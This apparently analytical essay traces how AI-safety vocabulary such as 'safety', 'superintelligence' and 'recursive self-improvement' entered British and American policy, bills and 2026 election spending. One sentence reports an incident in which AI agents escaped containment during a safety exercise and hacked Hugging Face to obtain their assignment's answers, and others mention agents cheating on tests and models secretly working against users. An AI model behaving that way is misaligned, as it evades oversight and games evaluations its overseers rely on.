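In Britain, officials described the change as a clarification. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security "from the start". The record mostly supports Hogarth, since his taskforce had explained its work in terms of cybersecurity and biosecurity in 2023, when the government was already leaving bias and misinformation to other bodies. But the institute's own 2024 list of safety-relevant properties included discrimination and biased outputs, so the new remit did exclude a subject the institute had counted as part of safety. In his letter, Kyle said his department would continue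 to deal with bias through other projects, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports technical and social remedies for discrimination. Neither he nor Hogarth said how many of the institute's researchers had worked on bias, and the practical loss may have been small.

There is good evidence that Britain's AI Security Institute continued to work on the AI-risk community's main concern. Five months after dropping "safety" from its name, it launched the Alignment Project, and its published research priorities include systems that might escape human control. It now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", which would also have suited its old name. It has also moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister.

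The American change went further. Lutnick kept tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, but limited them to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" is important because a tester can already ask a model for help with a chemical weapon and check the answer, whereas the fear of losing control is largely about systems that do not exist yet. The remit mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with AI systems made by America's adversaries, although a model from an American company that secretly worked against its users would be at least as worrying.

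In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center:

- spreading AI through the American economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- following the competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only "secure deployment" could easily include the possibility that an American model is itself dangerous.

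The center's publications changed in the same direction, though less sharply. Under its first name, it worked with its British counterpart to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, and it drafted guidelines for preventing misuse. The specific models named in the later entries on NIST's list of the center's work are all Chinese: several from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, and two from Z.ai. But the center also worked on another project with the British institute, and it has studied how to monitor AI systems after release and how AI agents cheat on tests, an old concern of alignment researchers. The center evidently still does some of this work, although its remit doesn't mention it.

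The consortium changed least. According to its FAQ, "much" of its earlier work will continue. One of its six groups still has "Bias Effects" in its name and still studies misinformation, but with an intelligence research agency, to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. The concern there is that misinformation could mislead government employees rather than voters. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, so at least one subject that most people would call safety is returning under the new name after lapsing under the old one.

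Money and staff are harder to compare, because neither Kyle nor Lutnick announced a new budget or number of employees with the new name. The British body had always been much better funded. Its predecessor started with £100 million, while Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. The Alignment Project's grants suggest that generous funding continued in Britain after the name change. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, four months before it was renamed.

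Others judged the changes by what they wanted the institutes to do. In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support. That reading was reasonable in June 2025, when it had seemed the institute might close, but it fits the focus areas of March 2026 less well. The Center for AI Policy had already advised Americans not to waste time on the name, provided their institute kept studying technical failures as well as misuse. The British institute has met that standard better than the American one.

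Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, was less concerned about the missing word "safety" than about who would do the testing. Britain had announced closer work with a defence laboratory while AI companies were selling their most advanced models for military use. Khlaaf feared that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to these systems being approved before they were ready, even though attackers might extract sensitive data from them. She wanted evaluations independent of partnerships with industry. The British press release gave her some reason for concern, since it also announced an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. The AI Security Institute tests those models, so one part of the government would be looking for faults in a product that another part hoped to use.

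The international network has continued its technical work. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports a later meeting in Seoul to agree on better testing methods. A good measurement of what a model can do is useful both to someone who wants to sell the model and to someone who wants to restrict it. This is probably one reason ten members with quite different policies could accept "measurement" more easily than "safety".

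### Has the vocabulary returned since September 2026?

The concern has partly returned to Washington, but without the word "safety" in official names. Even before Coxon's resignation that September, the administration was willing to discuss AI's dangers under the label of security. In June, the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations", but also promised not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

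Trump's own remarks changed more noticeably. On 14 September, according to the Associated Press, he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, CBS News reported, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

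These last two remarks are compatible. A guardrail keeps a car on the road without slowing it, and Trump did not say who should build one or what it should prevent. Voluntary tests by companies or a narrow law on biological weapons would count as guardrails. A licence required before training a large model would probably count as robust regulation. Trump had therefore accepted a small part of the claim, that AI needs some limits, while rejecting the strongest policies that could follow from it.

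On 4 December he went slightly further. He praised the term "super intelligence", then added that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful" with it (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He said this in passing and did not explain what being careful would involve. But he was talking about the technology's ability, not about criminals or foreign governments, so the danger he had in mind seems closer to the old subject of AI safety than to security.

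His officials have also begun to publish practical advice. Clayton's group has announced guidance on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI. CAISSI has published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title doesn't include the word "safety", though an engineer would recognise preparing for incidents during training and testing as safety work.

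## How "superintelligence" entered party politics

In September 2026 President Trump made "superintelligence" the government's name for AI, but the word originally described a hypothetical machine. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes Good's passage in his Situational Awareness essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* and imagines hundreds of millions of human-level AI systems doing a decade's work on better algorithms in a year or less.

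Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the idea its usual name. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...". A program that beats every chess champion doesn't qualify, because chess is only one domain, and neither does a machine slightly better than people at everything. In 2023 the word still sounded so much like science fiction that a guide for policy workers advised against using it.

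### How companies made the word ordinary

OpenAI at first used "superintelligence" in a sense close to Bostrom's. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It warned in the announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever then founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

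Investors took "superintelligence" as a forecast of growth. In June 2024 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, told shareholders that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as people would arrive in about ten years, and that he thought he was born to bring it about. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the superalignment team, started an investment fund named after his essay.

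In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work, including its existing product teams, as Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He said it would help people reach their goals, be better friends and get more out of smart glasses. That summer Microsoft used the phrase "medical superintelligence" for a system that diagnoses difficult cases better than doctors do. The phrase is a contradiction under Bostrom's definition, because a system that excels only at medicine is not superintelligent.

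The companies' meaning differs from Bostrom's in scope and in who is in charge. Bostrom described an agent that might pursue its own goals regardless of what people wanted, whereas Zuckerberg described an assistant that pursues its owner's goals, a much easier product to sell. Not every company dropped the older sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, treats "artificial superintelligence" as a stage beyond AGI on a scale that runs up to a theoretical limit. But by May 2026, as Sexton observed, the major laboratories were presenting their ordinary progress as a transition to superintelligence.

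Reporters adopted the word too, sometimes where their sources had not used it. In September, *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reported a warning from Anthropic researchers that "rogue versions of superintelligent AI could destroy humanity". The post it quoted as evidence, by Evan Hubinger, says only "AI".

### The 2025 call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter of 2023, published a second short statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The introduction described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is about as demanding as Bostrom's.

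Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed the superintelligence statement, as people in the field would have expected. More surprising signatories included Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, did not sign this one. It began with more than 800 signatures and had over 100,000 before the end of the year. Anyone could sign online, so the total is less informative than the political range of the prominent signatories.

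The statement gives no test for either condition. It does not specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether "public buy-in" means a referendum, a vote in Congress or a favorable opinion poll. Researchers might also struggle to agree that a superintelligence is controllable without building something close to one. These gaps matter less in an open letter, which is meant to show that many people want a halt, than they would in a law.

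By December 2025, more than 100 members of both houses of the British Parliament had backed a campaign by the non-profit ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The campaign warned in its statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. ControlAI itself wants an international treaty to stop anyone from building it. Backing a campaign commits a member of Parliament to very little, and the government had not proposed such a treaty.

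The institute's wording appeared in a U.S. bill about five months after the statement came out. A draft dated 24 March 2026 from Bernie Sanders' Senate office (2026) quotes the call for a prohibition, including both of its conditions, and the 2023 pause letter. Sanders introduced the bill the next day as the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The quotations are in the findings, which explain why Congress is acting but do not prohibit anything. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the operative part would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against, among other things, "existential risks".

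### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went further on 3 September. They announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' Senate office. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days later, so Coxon's warning brought the plan attention but did not cause it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points to an earlier event that Sanders himself mentioned, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment.

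Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private, hour-long briefing on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, with nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Tegmark co-founded the institute that published the call for a prohibition. Cotra wrote the 2020 report on timelines and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Here the vocabulary reached legislators directly, from two of the people who had helped to spread it.

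The two sponsors introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would:

- permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence
- pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems that took 10²⁵ or more operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and its rules
- after that, require companies that build or sell advanced AI to hold a charter from the department
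- direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence

Unlike the ban in the 2025 statement, this one has no conditions for lifting it. Sanders quoted the statement's conditions in March but had dropped them by September.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, speaking personally, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress. Progressives also wanted Democrats who might run for president to make it a priority, Wu (2026) reported in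 *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, and Sanders said that "candidates have got to start talking about it now".

### Could anyone enforce the definition?

The legal definition of superintelligence changed in the three weeks between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, counted a system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". That is closer to most definitions of AGI than to Bostrom's idea of superintelligence, and a good chatbot arguably meets it already. In the bill itself, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Under both versions, a system also counts if it could plan and carry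 out the disempowerment of humanity.

Suppose a regulator lists 1,000 mental tasks and tests a new model on all of them. The model does better than a typical adult on 700, a typical professional on 550, and the best human expert on 100.

| Definition | Is the model superintelligent? |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | No, because it does not far surpass the cleverest people at everything |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No, because 700 tasks are not "virtually all" |
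| Statement of October 2025 | No, because some people still beat it on most tasks |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Probably, since 700 tasks are a broad range |
| Bill, 23 September 2026 | Yes if "human" means an adult or a professional, no if it means the best expert |

Whether the bill covers a model depends on which humans the regulator compares it with and which tasks are on the list. A regulator who added 500 tasks in coding and mathematics could bring almost any recent model under the bill. A new department could settle both questions by regulation. Until it did, an engineer who guessed wrong could face up to 20 years in prison, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that ordinary people cannot understand well enough to obey.

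The second test is even harder, because nobody can safely observe whether a system is able to disempower humanity. A prosecutor would have to infer it from smaller abilities, such as hacking or deceiving people. The bill therefore lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and forbids systems that have any one of them. Three of these are the abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

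These traits are easier to test for than superintelligence, but some existing models already have them. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes this point by quoting the bill's sponsors. They complained in their press release that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. The bill forbids people to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company, and punishes recklessness as well as intent. Companies often can't tell before training a model what it will be able to do, so starting a large training run might itself be reckless.

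Supporters may answer that the bill is meant to do this, because a model's maker should not have it if it can break into other people's computers. According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which suggests that a company could repair some models without destroying them. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. A ban on every system that can deceive a human would be hard to reconcile with those statements.

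The pause is much easier to enforce than the ban, because it depends on a count of operations that a developer can estimate in advance. Its threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of California's. The pause's weakness is its end date, which a president who disliked AI could delay by leaving the department short of staff.

### A race to win

President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the day before Sanders and Bannon both appeared at a conference on AI legislation in Washington. On 22 September, the day before the bill was introduced, he told the UN General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. Roll Call reports that he described a race that the United States was leading and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

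On 4 October, three weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It will coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The group will consult consumers, religious organizations and AI companies, and report to Trump and his chief of staff.

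Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, including a program that sorts a hospital's appointments, so the name did not mean he had changed his mind about the danger. He thinks the danger is a hoax and had no reason to avoid an impressive word. Roll Call still explained that superintelligence usually refers to a theoretical AI beyond AGI, which is also theoretical, so voters who heard that America was winning at superintelligence could also hear that week that nobody had built it.

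Each speaker's use of the word also depends on different beliefs. Sanders must believe that a machine far more capable than people is possible, that it could arrive soon enough to need a law now, and that its makers would probably fail to control it. He does not have to think extinction is likely, and he compared the danger to Chernobyl and a pandemic. He also needs other countries to stop, because a ban in one country would not prevent others from creating the danger. The bill therefore calls for international agreements, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week.

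A company that sells superintelligence has to assume that the system will obey its users, because no customer wants an assistant that pursues its own goals. Zuckerberg's promise of superintelligence for everybody also assumes that millions of people can each have one without using it to hurt one another. OpenAI created its superalignment team because it did not think it could yet assume that a superintelligence would obey.

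Trump and Sanders both used the image of a race, which Sanders described as heading towards a cliff. A country can win Trump's race only if it can control the superintelligence it builds and stay ahead long enough for the lead to matter. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first has not won anything. The race makes more sense in Trump's broader meaning, as a contest over chips, customers and military software, but that contest has no end because AI will go on improving.

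### "Recursive self-improvement"

Good's idea that machines would design better machines is now called "recursive self-improvement", which enthusiasts and critics shorten to RSI. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* describes how it might begin. A company builds a model that is better at improving AI than its top researchers, so it has a strong incentive to hand the research over to the model.

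Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly each generation produces the next. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24 however many generations there are. If every generation takes 12 months, AI still improves itself, but at a steady pace that people can follow. Real progress would also run into limits such as the supply of chips.

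People often use the phrase in public without distinguishing these cases. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that AI tools which help scientists do AI research were "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The next month, Zuckerberg claimed to have seen "glimpses" of Meta's systems improving themselves. Sexton calls recursive self-improvement an "observable trend" and cites two AI agents, Claude Cowork and OpenAI Codex, whose code was written almost entirely by AI. But people still decided what to build, so this falls far short of the machine Good described.

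Laboratory leaders have also used the idea to ask the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down rather than a ban. In their statement, reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, they say that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and chief scientists and co-founders from Google and OpenAI.

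In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, a day after METR estimated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican votes. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason notes that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once, without defining it, and that its nearest rule covers any system able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. A narrower bill would have to specify how much of that research people must still do themselves.

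## What adoption of the words shows about influence

Casar's post "Ban RSI" shows that a phrase from the AI-risk community reached a congressman, but not how it reached him or whether anyone in the community changed his mind. Records of who paid, hired or advised whom are better evidence of influence.

### Money, jobs and drafts

In October 2023, Politico investigated the community's access to American lawmakers in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Much of the article is about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) effectively created in 2022. Horizon pays the salaries of technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

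When the article was published, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. A fellow in the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require licences for AI developers, had come directly from OpenAI.

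Open Philanthropy also gave much larger sums to organizations that advised officials or built AI:

| Recipient | Grants reported by Politico |
|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank | $55 million before its launch in 2019, $42 million in 2021 |
| OpenAI | $30 million in 2017 |
| RAND, a think tank | $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity in 2023 |
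| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million in late 2022 |

The same month, Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that several more AI think tanks had recently opened in the city, most of them linked to effective altruism.

Some of these people wrote proposals for laws. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher and effective altruist, said he had shared a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked the recipients of his email not to post the plan on the public internet because, according to RAND, it was not final. When Alstott and others testified to a Senate panel that September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark is unusually direct evidence of persuasion, although "underscored" suggests that he was already worried. *AI going rogue?*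 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of research on existential risk, notes that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft California's SB 1047.

The organizations disputed Politico's conclusions. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship was not for "the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not select people for their views on long-term risk. In a 2022 document that Politico found, Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they need not share any particular worldview. Heinrich's office said the senator made the decisions, and Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI. Fortune (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", but Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Other groups also pay for congressional fellows, and both supporters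 and critics of the network blamed Washington's shortage of staff who understand technology.

A fellowship gives someone access to a senator but does not necessarily change the senator's policy. Rounds, for example, had a Horizon AI fellow in 2023 and introduced his bill on AGI in 2025. The fellow may have interested him in the subject, but the bill came two years later, and a senator who works on defence had other reasons to think about advanced weapons. Licensing is a clearer example. Alstott and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, both recommended it to Congress in 2023, and Congress has still not required it.

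Appointments to government posts are stronger evidence of influence, because appointees can decide what to test or fund. Matheny had overseen policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and Paul Christiano became head of safety at the American AI institute. But Politico's statement that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts on advanced AI was exaggerated, because intelligence and security officials also advised the British taskforce.

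### The 2026 midterm elections

By 2026 people on both sides of the argument were also paying for election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

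Its main rival, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic had given $20 million by March 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), and $40 million by early November, according to Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic barred the non-profit that received its money from spending it on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). This condition may matter less than it seems, since a group given money for policy work can spend more of its other income on campaigning.

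The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry group defeated a candidate but did not replace him with an opponent of regulation. Public First may have had more effect in North Carolina, where it spent $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, who finished primary night barely 1,000 votes ahead.

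Gage puts total spending by both sides at $72.3 million and finds that groups that wanted more regulation outspent the industry side, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Stan cites another count that puts the total at $79 million.

| Network | Main backers | Results in the general election, by Gage's account |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
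| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei | Its four listed Democrats won; four of its five listed Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only one competitive race for Leading the Future. It was in South Carolina, where the group spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

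These results are weak evidence of the power of either side's message. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that supported Democrats did well. Public First backed candidates of both parties in the same cause, and its results differed almost entirely by party. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local contests. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI was probably part of wider worries about the economy and corruption that did decide votes.

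Democratic advertisements about technology also drew on these wider worries. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that campaigns against large technology companies, found Democratic messages on technology in 136 races. The most common theme tied large technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned about the dangers of AI. Tech Oversight had found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned "Big Tech".

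Reporters still used the community's vocabulary to describe the contest. The Transformer tracker that Gage used sorts the groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety". Gage objects that these labels hide differences, because Guardrails Alliance thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. A teachers' union that fears the power of AI companies therefore appears under "safety" beside an Anthropic researcher who fears extinction. In the *Washington Examiner* article *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, the Republican commentator Spicer (2026) also wrote that the party had lost ground on "AI safety". A Republican administration had removed that term from the name of the American institute a year earlier.

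### Four explanations for a word's success

Officials may adopt a word because someone has persuaded them of the argument behind it, because people who already use it have joined their staff, because companies benefit from it, or because events have created a need for it. These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
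|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Officials explain the reasons themselves and act on them at some cost | They use the word but ignore the argument |
| Personnel network | The wording matches one group's papers, and its members work in the office | Offices with no such staff adopt the same wording just as quickly |
| Company interest | Companies propose the wording and gain from its use | Companies resist rules based on it |
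| Events | Unconnected people adopt it soon after the same event | The same event leads different governments to different words |

The British government's use of "frontier AI" is a good case for comparison because the wording and dates are well documented. ChatGPT's fame and company leaders' warnings about extinction explain why the government wanted a category for the most powerful models in 2023, but not why it chose this term. The EU and the US saw the same events and chose "general-purpose AI" and "dual-use foundation model" for their main legal texts. Britain also already had a usable term, since its taskforce had "Foundation Model" in its name.

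The personnel network explains the choice better. The government's September definition matched GovAI's word for word, and the taskforce had advisers and staff from the same circle, although nobody has identified who copied it.

Then, in October, the government switched to a definition very close to the Frontier Model Forum's, a change that company interest could explain. The October wording therefore supports Stilgoe's complaint about industry influence more than the September wording does.

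Persuasion is the hardest form of influence to assess. Ministers accepted that these models might threaten public safety and paid for research on them, but Sunak rejected the compulsory rules proposed alongside the term. The institute continued to study loss of control even after it dropped "safety" from its name. This suggests some officials believed the argument, though staff from the community could have kept the work going without convincing any ministers.

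The network is therefore the best explanation for the word, but a weaker one for the policy. Britain had promised £100 million before the taskforce turned to safety, and the heads of three companies had argued in person for a summit. Some people also fit more than one explanation. Amodei had worried about AI risk for years and ran a company that the new category would affect, so the evidence cannot fully separate the influence of his beliefs from that of his business interests.

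The explanations would rank differently for another word. President Trump said he disliked the sound of "artificial", which is enough to explain his preference for "super intelligence" without the influence of an adviser from a rationalist forum.

### Does the language serve large firms?

Bareis and colleagues argue that the vocabulary makes speculation look like expert knowledge. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic research and got 233 results, which they cut to 81 by removing duplicates and unsuitable articles. Many authors compared people with machines as if the two were rivals. Very few discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics.

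The review found that calculations of future risk were "very widespread". One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Another suggested that one kind of AI agent could reduce the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers create an impression of precision, turn authors into "experts" and imply that somebody must act. They also think AI companies benefit, because warnings that their products are uncontrollable attract attention and can raise their value.

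The criticism of false precision is convincing, because nobody can measure a risk of 0.05% for an event that has never happened. But Bareis and colleagues did not test whether readers trust an argument more when it includes a number, and they do not report how many of the 81 papers made such calculations. They also excluded the forum posts and think-tank reports in which much of the vocabulary developed. As one political example, they write that Vice President JD Vance's close ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of American policymaking. That example fits badly, because Vance dismissed worries about safety at the Paris summit and Andreessen helped fund Leading the Future.

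Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more radical argument in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*. They trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping ideologies, for which TESCREAL is an acronym, and to earlier ideas about improving the human species, including eugenics. The seven include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a moral priority. In their view, promises of utopia and warnings of extinction come from the same movement, and talk of "safety" helps the people building AI avoid responsibility for the harm it already does. This history helps explain why some people both fear AGI and try to build it, but the origins of the fear don't show whether it is justified.

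Defenders of the vocabulary can point out that companies opposed bills that used it. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to SB 1047 in 2024. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reports that Leading the Future attacked Bores after he sponsored the RAISE Act. According to The Next Web (2026), the industry mainly wants a single national framework instead of different state laws. If the language simply served large firms, their investors would hardly have spent millions of dollars to defeat someone who wrote it into law.

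This answers the claim that companies want strict rules to shut out competitors, but only for some companies. Anthropic has supported tighter rules, and a large company can afford to comply with them more easily than a small one. Critics also still have a good argument that a company can benefit from a reputation for building something dangerously powerful while opposing any law that treats it as dangerous. Sam Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI by 2023, but OpenAI's president was later a major donor to the campaign for light regulation. Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", though his company later supported tighter rules.

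### "Doomer" and "fearmongering"

Opponents have taken up some of the community's language too. The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. By about 2008, people on internet forums about the end of cheap oil were using it for those who expected society to collapse, and others later used it for people who had lost hope about the climate. In AI it became a label for almost anyone who wanted more caution. In December 2025, Punchbowl News described the coming election fight as one between "AI boomers" and "AI doomers", according to the blog Awesome Capital (2025). The "doomers" were former lawmakers of both parties who wanted stronger regulation and tighter export controls. People can favour both policies for reasons of trade or national security without expecting a disaster.

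Unlike the label, which attacks a person's temperament, the charge of fearmongering is about their motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is an industry's control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks's side also had money at stake. Irwin and colleagues report that executives at his venture-capital firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group.

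Republicans made the same charge a year later. In autumn 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said on television that AI could lead to "a billion deaths". Fox News' *GOP senators skeptical of Bill Gates’ ‘fearmongering’ AI warning* (2026) reports that Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, called the remark "incredibly irresponsible". He suspected that Gates wanted the public to demand rules that would help a handful of AI companies. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, used the question to criticise Republicans for letting companies do what they wanted.

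Angus King, an independent from Maine, replied that some people in AI had suggested a 10% chance of wiping out all humanity, which was worse than what Gates had said. The senator was right by Bostrom's definition, since humanity could recover from a billion deaths but not from extinction. He also cited a probability, which none of the members of Congress quoted after Coxon's resignation did, although he did not call it a p(doom). Cornyn's answer did not address probability. A warning can be sincere, profitable and true at the same time, so evidence that someone gains from it is a reason to check their claims but not to assume that they are wrong.

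### What wide repetition proves

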